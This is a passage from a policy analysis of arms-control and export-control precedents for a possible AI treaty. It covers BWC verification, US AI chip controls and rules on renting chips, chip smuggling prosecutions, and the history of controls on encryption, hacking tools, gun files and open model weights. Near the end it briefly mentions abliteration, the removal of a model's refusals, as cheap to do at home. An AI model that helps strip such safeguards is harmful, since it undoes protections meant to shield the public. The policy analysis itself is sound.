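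In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding", whereas China officially supports a binding protocol with verification. In September 2025 Trump promised the General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for biological weapons, and American officials held an event on the idea that December. Guthrie asked whether governments would trust a system whose reasoning they could not follow, and whether secret data used to train it might leak. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export restrictions as another deep dispute, between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse to export it.

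The support unit calculated that by late August delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. The unresolved parts include the role of consensus, which in practice lets any one of the 189 parties block a decision. This matters for the design of an AI treaty because a rule that reassures states when they join can later stop them from fixing the treaty's flaws.

Agreement in December would only send the draft to a review conference in 2027. Guthrie infers from the timetable that substantive negotiations on verification might follow the next one, in 2032, and that a new organisation is at least a decade away. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if the talks fail. An inspectorate's methods might also be outdated by the time it is set up. According to the International Science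 Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), lists of pathogens and visits to facilities are increasingly inadequate as biotechnology and AI change the threat.

The section on national laws was the shortest in the draft that delegates discussed in August 2025. It mostly encouraged governments to adopt codes of conduct, name contact points and submit their forms on time. After a long debate that December, the wording on national laws was no stronger than what earlier meetings had accepted.

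### Whether a weak treaty still worked

Guthrie argues that critics of the Convention overlook a success. Biological weapons have not spread widely, though commentators feared for half a century that they would. He gives the treaty much of the credit. IFSH's *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), a volume from a peace research institute in Hamburg, also credits the treaty with building a global consensus against turning biology into a weapon. No government now openly claims a right to such weapons, though many once worked on them.

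The norm has also influenced private conduct. The supplier's employee reported Harris even though there was no law on plague bacteria to enforce, and DNA companies began screening before any government required it. The companies were also protecting their reputations, but those were at risk only because customers and neighbours find biological weapons repugnant.

It is hard to know how much of the restraint the treaty caused, because biological weapons are unpredictable and hard to make, and armies have had other ways to kill people. Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to cause mass casualties with anthrax before it turned to sarin. The Soviet programme also shows that a government could sign the Convention, denounce biological weapons in public and produce them for years without consequences. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the Convention, and the evidence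 about states supports them.

Among private actors, the norm against biological weapons restrained people who already shared it, but it gave police no legal means of acting against anyone who did not. The United States adopted its main controls on possession only after a man had bought plague bacteria by mail and five people had died from anthrax. States without such incidents have had less reason to legislate, and nobody has the authority to press them to do so.

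A similarly weak treaty on AI would have less support from existing norms, because few people find software that can copy itself abhorrent. When the BWC was drafted, almost everyone already abhorred the deliberate spread of disease, and the Geneva Protocol had banned its use in war since 1925.

The exception is AI that helps people make biological weapons, to which the long-standing norm against those weapons fully applies. Article IV may already apply too. If a model gives substantial help to someone trying to produce a pathogen as a weapon, controls on that model are arguably among the "necessary measures" that every party promised to take. But a state that disagreed could decline to adopt such controls, because the Convention has no body with the authority to overrule it.

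## Export controls: licences for AI chips and rented computing power

Informal groups of exporting countries, not the biological and chemical weapons treaties, list the laboratory and factory equipment that a company needs permission to sell abroad. Each member country applies the lists to its own companies through a licensing law. Resolution 1540 requires every state to have export controls of some kind, but most of the technical detail comes from these groups. The United States has used its own licensing law to control who may buy the most powerful AI chips since 2022, and has also used it to limit who may rent them since November 2026.

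### The four supplier groups

| Group | Began | Members | What its lists cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material and equipment, and industrial goods useful for making a bomb |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 43 | Chemical ingredients, pathogens and the equipment for handling them |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, drones and their parts |
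| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional weapons, and civilian goods with military uses, such as advanced electronics |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group was a response to Iraq's attacks on Iran using chemical weapons made with ingredients bought from Western firms.

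None of the four groups rests on a treaty. Members agree by consensus on lists of goods and on guidelines for judging licence applications, but these commitments are not legally binding. The lists bind a company only once its government has written them into law. The European Union, for example, merges the groups' lists into one annex to its regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The annex applies directly to exporters in every member state, and each state sets its own penalties.

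In the United States, a deliberate violation can bring 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also issue a denial order, which cuts a company off from American goods. It issued one in April 2018 against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had shipped American parts to Iran and then misled investigators. ZTE halted its main operations within a month. Although no treaty obliged it to, it agreed to pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow to get the order lifted.

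Members also tell one another which sales they have refused. If one member of the nuclear, missile or Australia group has refused a sale, another member is supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. This rule was meant to counter the fatalism of Khan's suppliers. Wassenaar members can approve a sale that another member has refused and only have to report it afterwards.

The lists change slowly because changes require consensus. Russia belongs to every group except the Australia Group, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 it has blocked many additions to the Wassenaar list. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several others acted outside the Arrangement, adopting matching controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States restricted AI chips without waiting for any group to agree.

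### Goods that are not on the list, and goods that have already left

As with the chemical treaty, a buyer can get around a control list by looking for goods just outside it. Iraq equipped its weapons programmes in the 1980s partly with goods that fell slightly below the listed specifications. Western governments responded in the early 1990s with catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited end use. A government can also require a licence for a particular sale by notifying the exporter in writing.

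American law counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to investigate. A catch-all control still depends on someone having grounds for suspicion. It could in principle have applied to the aluminium for Khan's Malaysian factory, but only if the seller had doubted the claim that the metal was for oil and gas parts.

Exporters have to check their customers. They collect a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what, compare the names with government blacklists, and look for warning signs, such as a buyer that declines installation or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. Officials may visit the customer before they grant a licence, or afterwards to see whether the goods are still there. A visit abroad needs the host government's consent.

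The controls still apply after the first sale. If a company in Dubai buys a controlled American machine and sells it on to Iran, it needs an American licence for the second sale too. The United States also claims control over foreign products if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of their value, usually 25 per cent, and over some products that contain no such parts but were made with American technology. This last claim matters a great deal for AI, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips and many of them never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, extended the claim further in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

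A government can also restrict what its nationals do when no controlled goods are involved. In October 2022 BIS required "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A state that joined an AI treaty could likewise forbid its citizens and companies to work on a prohibited system anywhere, including in countries outside the treaty. This would fill the gap that the chemical treaty leaves for companies abroad.

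### AI chips from 2022 to 2026

In August 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first AI chip control by letter, telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its best chips for training AI, the A100 and the forthcoming H100. On 7 October BIS issued a general rule covering chips above a set performance level, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts.

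The rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed two versions for China, the A800 and the H800, that kept most of the power but exchanged data more slowly. Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, testified to Congress that American officials understood the problem by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to change the thresholds. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, though it did not disclose how much came from the two chips. Any AI prohibition with a numerical threshold would give developers the same incentive to build something just beneath it, and a treaty body working by consensus would probably need more than ten months to respond.

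The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operate. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the rule by buying the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

In its last weeks, the Biden administration tried to extend AI export controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced national caps, and countries under arms embargo remained shut out. The framework also controlled some unpublished model weights. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), it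 expected cloud providers that risked abetting a violation to ask customers whether they meant to export the models they had trained, and to apply for a licence if necessary.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Two days earlier, after complaints from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The framework had moved the 2023 rule on Chinese subsidiaries to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether the rule still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

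In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklists to companies that a listed firm mostly owns, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November, during a truce in the trade dispute with China (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 it loosened the chip controls. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, cap a product's shipments there at half the volume sold for use in the United States. They also require the buyer to screen its own customers, so that blacklisted companies cannot use the chips remotely.

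### Renting the chips instead of buying them

That last condition concerned a 17-year-old gap. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning made sense for ordinary software, because if a foreign customer runs a program on an American server and cannot download it, no goods or code have left the country.

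The distinction makes little practical difference for AI, because a developer can use the result of a computation wherever the chips are. A Chinese company that could not import a thousand H100s could lawfully rent them in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. BIS had warned in May 2025 that a provider might still need a licence if it knew that the customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training remained lawful.

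BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, or in China or another arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

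"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese developer from training a frontier model at one site, but a small group could still retrain someone else's model.

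BIS anticipated some obvious ways around the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. If an operator bought its chips for a permitted purpose and later turns them over to Chinese customers, the change needs a licence, even if the operator took no part in the original sale. The rules also cover chips inside foreign-made servers. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A customer could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, although splitting a large training run that way is hard.

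The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling, but it exempts qualifying American companies operating there. It formally repeals most of the 2025 framework.

BIS still regulates the chips rather than the rental itself, but makes their lawful use depend on whom the data centre serves. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the old opinion without overturning it. Regulating the chips gives BIS authority over a Malaysian data centre serving a Chinese customer, even though neither party is American and the only connection to the United States may be the technology in the chips.

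### How much gets through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that they moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

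Both estimates extrapolate from known cases, so their upper ends depend on guesses about what investigators miss. The lower end of Epoch's range is firmer, since indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. Trade statistics are also consistent with the estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, about six times the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded exporting to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, but the gap is rarely this large.

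The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the United States charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that this company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

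According to the indictment, when Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the machines, the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly later prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and security cameras filmed them using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Co-founder Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and the company is not a defendant, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). If the allegations are true, counting machines is a poor way to verify an AI agreement. An inspector would have to see the chips running, and ideally what they were running.

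On 8 December prosecutors charged another man, Shuwei Shao, in the same case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, and its customers. The Commerce Department had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The same month American agents, together with Singaporean police, inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice (2026) published this chronology in a joint statement with the Commerce Department in November. Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed immediately, but the criminal investigation was still going on 17 months later.

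According to the same statement, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* covers four of them, and its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* covers another three, whom prosecutors accuse of trying to send chips through Thailand. Convictions include those of Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, who pleaded guilty in 2025 over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

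The departments also said that financial penalties across all export cases were 18 times higher than under President Biden. A few large settlements can produce such a jump. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that reached SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. A fine may change how companies like these behave, because they have assets, reputations and lawyers who read the rules, but it is unlikely to deter a broker who can close one shell company and open another.

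BIS is small for this job. In the mid-2020s it had fewer than 600 employees and an annual budget of about $191 million, less than Nvidia's daily revenue. It had about a dozen enforcement officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since given it more money, but hiring people who understand data centres and can work in places like Kuala Lumpur takes time.

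### A few suppliers instead of many users

With so few staff, BIS depends on the chip industry being concentrated in a few companies, which DNA synthesis is not. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, TSMC makes nearly all of those, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the finest circuits. A government that persuades or compels these three companies affects every developer that needs large numbers of advanced chips, including developers it has never heard of.

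The Bureau of Industry and Security has shifted much of the work of checking onto companies. In January 2025, after reports that Huawei had obtained chips from TSMC through an intermediary, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* created a presumption that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless there is adequate evidence to the contrary. The manufacturer therefore has to find out what it is making and for whom. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption. A regulator could similarly presume that a training run above a certain size needs a licence until the developer shows otherwise.

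Cloud providers are in some ways a better point of control than chipmakers. A chipmaker can refuse a customer only before the sale, while a provider keeps the hardware and can end the service at any time. The provider also has payment records and can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long. It usually cannot tell what the customer is training, and customers would object if it looked, but the scale of use alone distinguishes a developer attempting a frontier model from nearly everyone else.

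Export licensing is much weaker against uses that need few chips. A person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model may need only one, perhaps one sold for video games. Nobody could license every such sale, and trying would burden millions of people who want the chip for something else. Chips already in use are also hard to recover, so controls introduced after a treaty would miss a large stock of hardware.

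### Whose prohibition is it?

Supporters say the chip controls have slowed China down, and there is some evidence for this. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted that Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, and judged this domestic supply too small to train frontier models. Smuggled chips cost more, come without the maker's support and may stop arriving. If smuggling did supply a third of China's computing power, the controls failed to stop a large share of the supply, but Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more if they could have done so openly.

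Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years and that the controls had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and China had been trying to build a chip industry long before 2022. Still, a guaranteed domestic market must have helped Huawei. If Chinese substitutes eventually match Nvidia's chips, the United States will lose much of its ability to restrict Chinese developers, whether under a safety agreement or for other purposes. Such controls may work best for a limited period, which governments would need to use to agree on something more durable.

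The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because the officials who enforce the rules describe them in terms of national advantage. When John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, announced the Super Micro charges, he called the chips "the product of American ingenuity" and promised to "protect that advantage". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pairs national security with a commitment to promote American technology around the world. The loosening of January 2026 is also consistent with this. It allowed sales to a rival on condition that American customers received twice as many chips, and no government would sell on those terms if the chips were as dangerous as nerve agent.

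Export controls have always mixed national security, a legitimate aim, with commercial interests. Other governments have less reason to help enforce a rule that serves one country's lead than one they all helped to write. In 1982, for example, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. China has responded to the chip controls with a complaint at the World Trade Organization and similar rules of its own. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It suspended the rule during the truce.

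The chip rules also differ from a red line in that BIS considers where a customer's parent company is headquartered, whereas a red line would concern what the customer is building. A Chinese hospital group that wanted a large cluster in Malaysia to read medical scans could need a licence. The rule would not prevent an American company from installing the same chips there and training a system that copies itself.

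Governments could keep the existing licensing system but change the conditions for getting a licence. Members of an AI agreement could license chips only to data centres that check their customers, report very large training runs and refuse prohibited ones, whatever the customer's nationality. There is a precedent for involving the host government. In October 2024 BIS created a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that they could import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The host country had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country was therefore making a promise about a private company's conduct, and the company would lose its chips if that promise was broken. China would have little reason to join such an arrangement unless it received chips in return, which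 current American policy is largely designed to prevent.

### Nothing to license at home

Even a fairer system of export controls would not cover many of the most important AI developers. Export controls apply when something crosses a border, or when someone abroad resells it or changes its use. Most frontier developers are American, and they can buy chips from an American company, install them in an American data centre and train a model with American staff, all without anyone exporting anything.

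American export law does not currently require OpenAI to obtain a licence before training a model in Texas, whatever the model can do. Older export control regimes left less of a gap because other laws covered domestic activity. A German company needs an export licence to sell a chemical reactor to Syria, and it would also commit a crime if it made sarin in Germany. For AI, export controls came before the domestic prohibition they would normally support. A treaty would have to supply that prohibition, and the performance thresholds and customer checks that BIS developed for foreign buyers could then help enforce it at home.

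## Published software: encryption, gun files and open model weights

Governments have tried to license software as well as chips, with less success. Lawyers use the term "intangible transfer" for passing on controlled software or knowledge by download, email, remote access or teaching. Customs officers have nothing to inspect in such a transfer, and each recipient can make a perfect copy for the next. The United States tried such controls on encryption in the 1990s. From 2013, it tried them on files for printing guns, and the Wassenaar countries tried them on hacking tools.

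### Encryption

Until the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of strong encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and banks and online shops came to depend on it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. The US government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strong ones (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*).

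In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email. Somebody put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had it. Customs investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

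The export rules did not cover printed books. In 1994 officials let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code on it. PGP's supporters used this exemption to export a later version. They printed its source code as a set of books, posted them to Europe and had volunteers scan the pages to rebuild a working program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people can read, to express and test ideas, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech applied. EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, an account by the digital rights group that backed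 him, presents this as a ruling that source code is protected speech. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules first. The judges sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000, and it ended in 2003 without setting a precedent.

Under the new rules of January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code online without a licence, as long as they told the government where it was. That October, officials extended this to free programs compiled from such code (Federal Register, 2000). In 2011, BIS stopped regulating most of those programs. It reasoned that removing the controls had no effect on policy because anyone could already download the programs (Mondaq, 2011).

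Commercial pressure probably did more than Bernstein's lawsuit to end the controls. American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that faced no such restrictions, and in a 1996 study the National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still got it, including those who worried the security agencies most. The controls also did lasting damage, because engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick web browsers into using them.

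Such a delay is useful if the danger comes from millions of people using a technology, but much less useful for a red line on self-copying AI, which one determined group with one copy could cross.

### Hacking tools

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls relating to "intrusion software" to their control list, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The negotiators controlled the products used to create, deliver and command the spyware, and the technology for developing it. They left out the spyware itself, because anyone carrying an infected phone abroad would then have been exporting it.

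The word "technology" caused the trouble. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program often explains to its maker how an attacker could exploit it. If the maker is abroad, that explanation could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015 BIS proposed American rules that would require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of uncertainty over Japan's version of the controls.

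BIS shelved its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents. American rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

The controls never covered tools in the public domain, so anyone could still download Metasploit, a free program for testing whether attackers can break into a network. They also did not stop leaks. In July 2015 someone broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and published its source code and several exploits for unpatched flaws. Criminals were using some of the exploits within days.

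Licensing did give governments some power over the companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher over unlicensed sales to Turkey. A spyware company has offices and customers who expect updates, so a government can find it and hurt its business. An AI treaty would face the same drafting problem, because a ban on "technology for developing" self-copying systems would cover researchers who build such systems in a sealed laboratory to learn how to stop them.

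### Printable guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson's group Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May the US State Department told the group to take them down, on the theory that posting a file where foreigners could download it was an export of arms data. Americans could lawfully have the files and print the gun for their own use, so the government objected only to foreigners' access.

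Defense Distributed complied and then sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, refused to suspend the licence requirement while the case continued. Judge Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, found that the lower court could reasonably put national security ahead of the group's free speech claim. He did not decide the constitutional question, and he noted that all the files were still circulating on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

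The government was winning the case when the State Department agreed, in a 2018 settlement, to let the group publish. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and a judge in Seattle struck down the settlement because the department had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice or explained why it no longer thought the files dangerous, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). Officials then moved the files from the State Department's rules to BIS's looser ones. More states sued, but in April 2021 an appeals court held that judges could not review the transfer, as Courthouse News reported.

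BIS kept one restriction. Its guidance, repeated in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), requires a licence to post a file that a user can turn, with little or no extra work, into instructions for making a complete gun or its frame or receiver. The rule doesn't cover drawings that need real engineering first. Defense Distributed resumed publication in 2020 but now screens visitors and refuses anyone outside the United States.

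It also refuses residents of New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence, because in 2018 that state made it a crime to send them such files. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge to the law. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but not "purely functional code", and that courts should ask who is communicating with whom, how people use the code and what ideas it conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did or expressed, and it had declined a chance to add those details.

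According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision nevertheless improves technology companies' chances of claiming free-speech protection, if judges find their code expressive. In August, Defense Distributed asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*). New Jersey had chosen not to reply, but the Court told it to respond by 26 October, which means at least one justice was interested (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

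Thirteen years after the State Department's letter, legal pressure has led one publisher to stop giving the files to ordinary visitors to its website from New Jersey or Germany. The Liberator's files are still online, however, and other designers have since published designs for better guns. Rebels in Myanmar have fought with the FGC-9, a printable carbine that a designer in Germany helped to develop, although German law forbids making guns without a licence.

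### How publication removes a licence requirement

Export law usually exempts information that is already public. In the United States, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software or technology from BIS's rules once its owner has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The Wassenaar lists have a similar exemption for the public domain.

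The exemption exists because requiring a licence to publish ideas conflicts with free speech, and because controlling a file's export achieves nothing once everyone has it. The American text makes two exceptions to the exemption, for some encryption software and for gun files that are ready to print. A government that joined an AI treaty could likewise add another exception for models that cross a red line.

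The first American control on model weights kept the exemption for published software. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models at the time. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies could use an exception if they stored the weights securely, but BIS would by default refuse licences to most others. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export law.

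Open-weight models were exempt at any size. A company that wanted to send a very large model privately to a customer in India would probably have been denied a licence, but it could have published the same model online without one. BIS defended this by arguing that open models lagged behind closed ones at the time and that their benefits outweighed their risks.

Under BIS's rule, a closed model built on an open one needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. A company starting from an open model trained with 10^26 operations could therefore add about 3.3 × 10^25 before the control applied. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, even above the main threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Each release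 of a stronger open model would therefore have loosened BIS's control on closed ones.

Nobody had to comply with any of this, because the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reported. But the rule stayed in the regulations until BIS repealed most of it in November 2026, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it.

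An American ban on publishing certain weights would end up in court. Weights are long lists of numbers that nobody reads, so under Krause's test they look more functional than Bernstein's source code. A university that released weights for others to study would have a better claim to be expressing something. Even if weights were protected as speech, a ban could still be upheld. Krause notes that in 2001 another appeals court treated code for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law targeted what the code did. A ban limited to models that fail a specific safety test has a fair chance of surviving on the same ground. A licence requirement for every large model would be easier to challenge.

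### Open models in 2026

In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in late 2025, compared with roughly a year in its 2024 estimate. These estimates rely mostly on benchmarks, which can overstate the ability of models tuned for them, and they exclude the stronger systems that leading laboratories have not released.

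The main Chinese publishers of open models are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Mistral publishes them in France, and several American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, have also done so. A ban on publication that left out China would miss the strongest open models. If it left out the United States and France, China would have little reason to join.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence, with its weights and architecture, need not prepare the technical documentation that closed developers must keep for regulators and customers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents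 and protect the model against theft, even if it plans to publish the weights.

That threshold missed some of the strongest open models. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but only after identifying it.

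California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no general exemption for open weights. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company above that revenue must follow the same rules whether it publishes such a model or keeps it private.

### Who answers for a modified model

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a downloaded model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far more than an individual could run. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so someone who does it at home and posts the result has none of these duties.

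California's legislature took a different approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required the original developer of a very large model to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm from modified copies as well. The duty would not have covered copies whose modifier had spent at least $10 million on further training. Developers objected that they could not foresee what other people would do with a model. Supporters replied that a company that could not make a model safe against cheap modification should not publish it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

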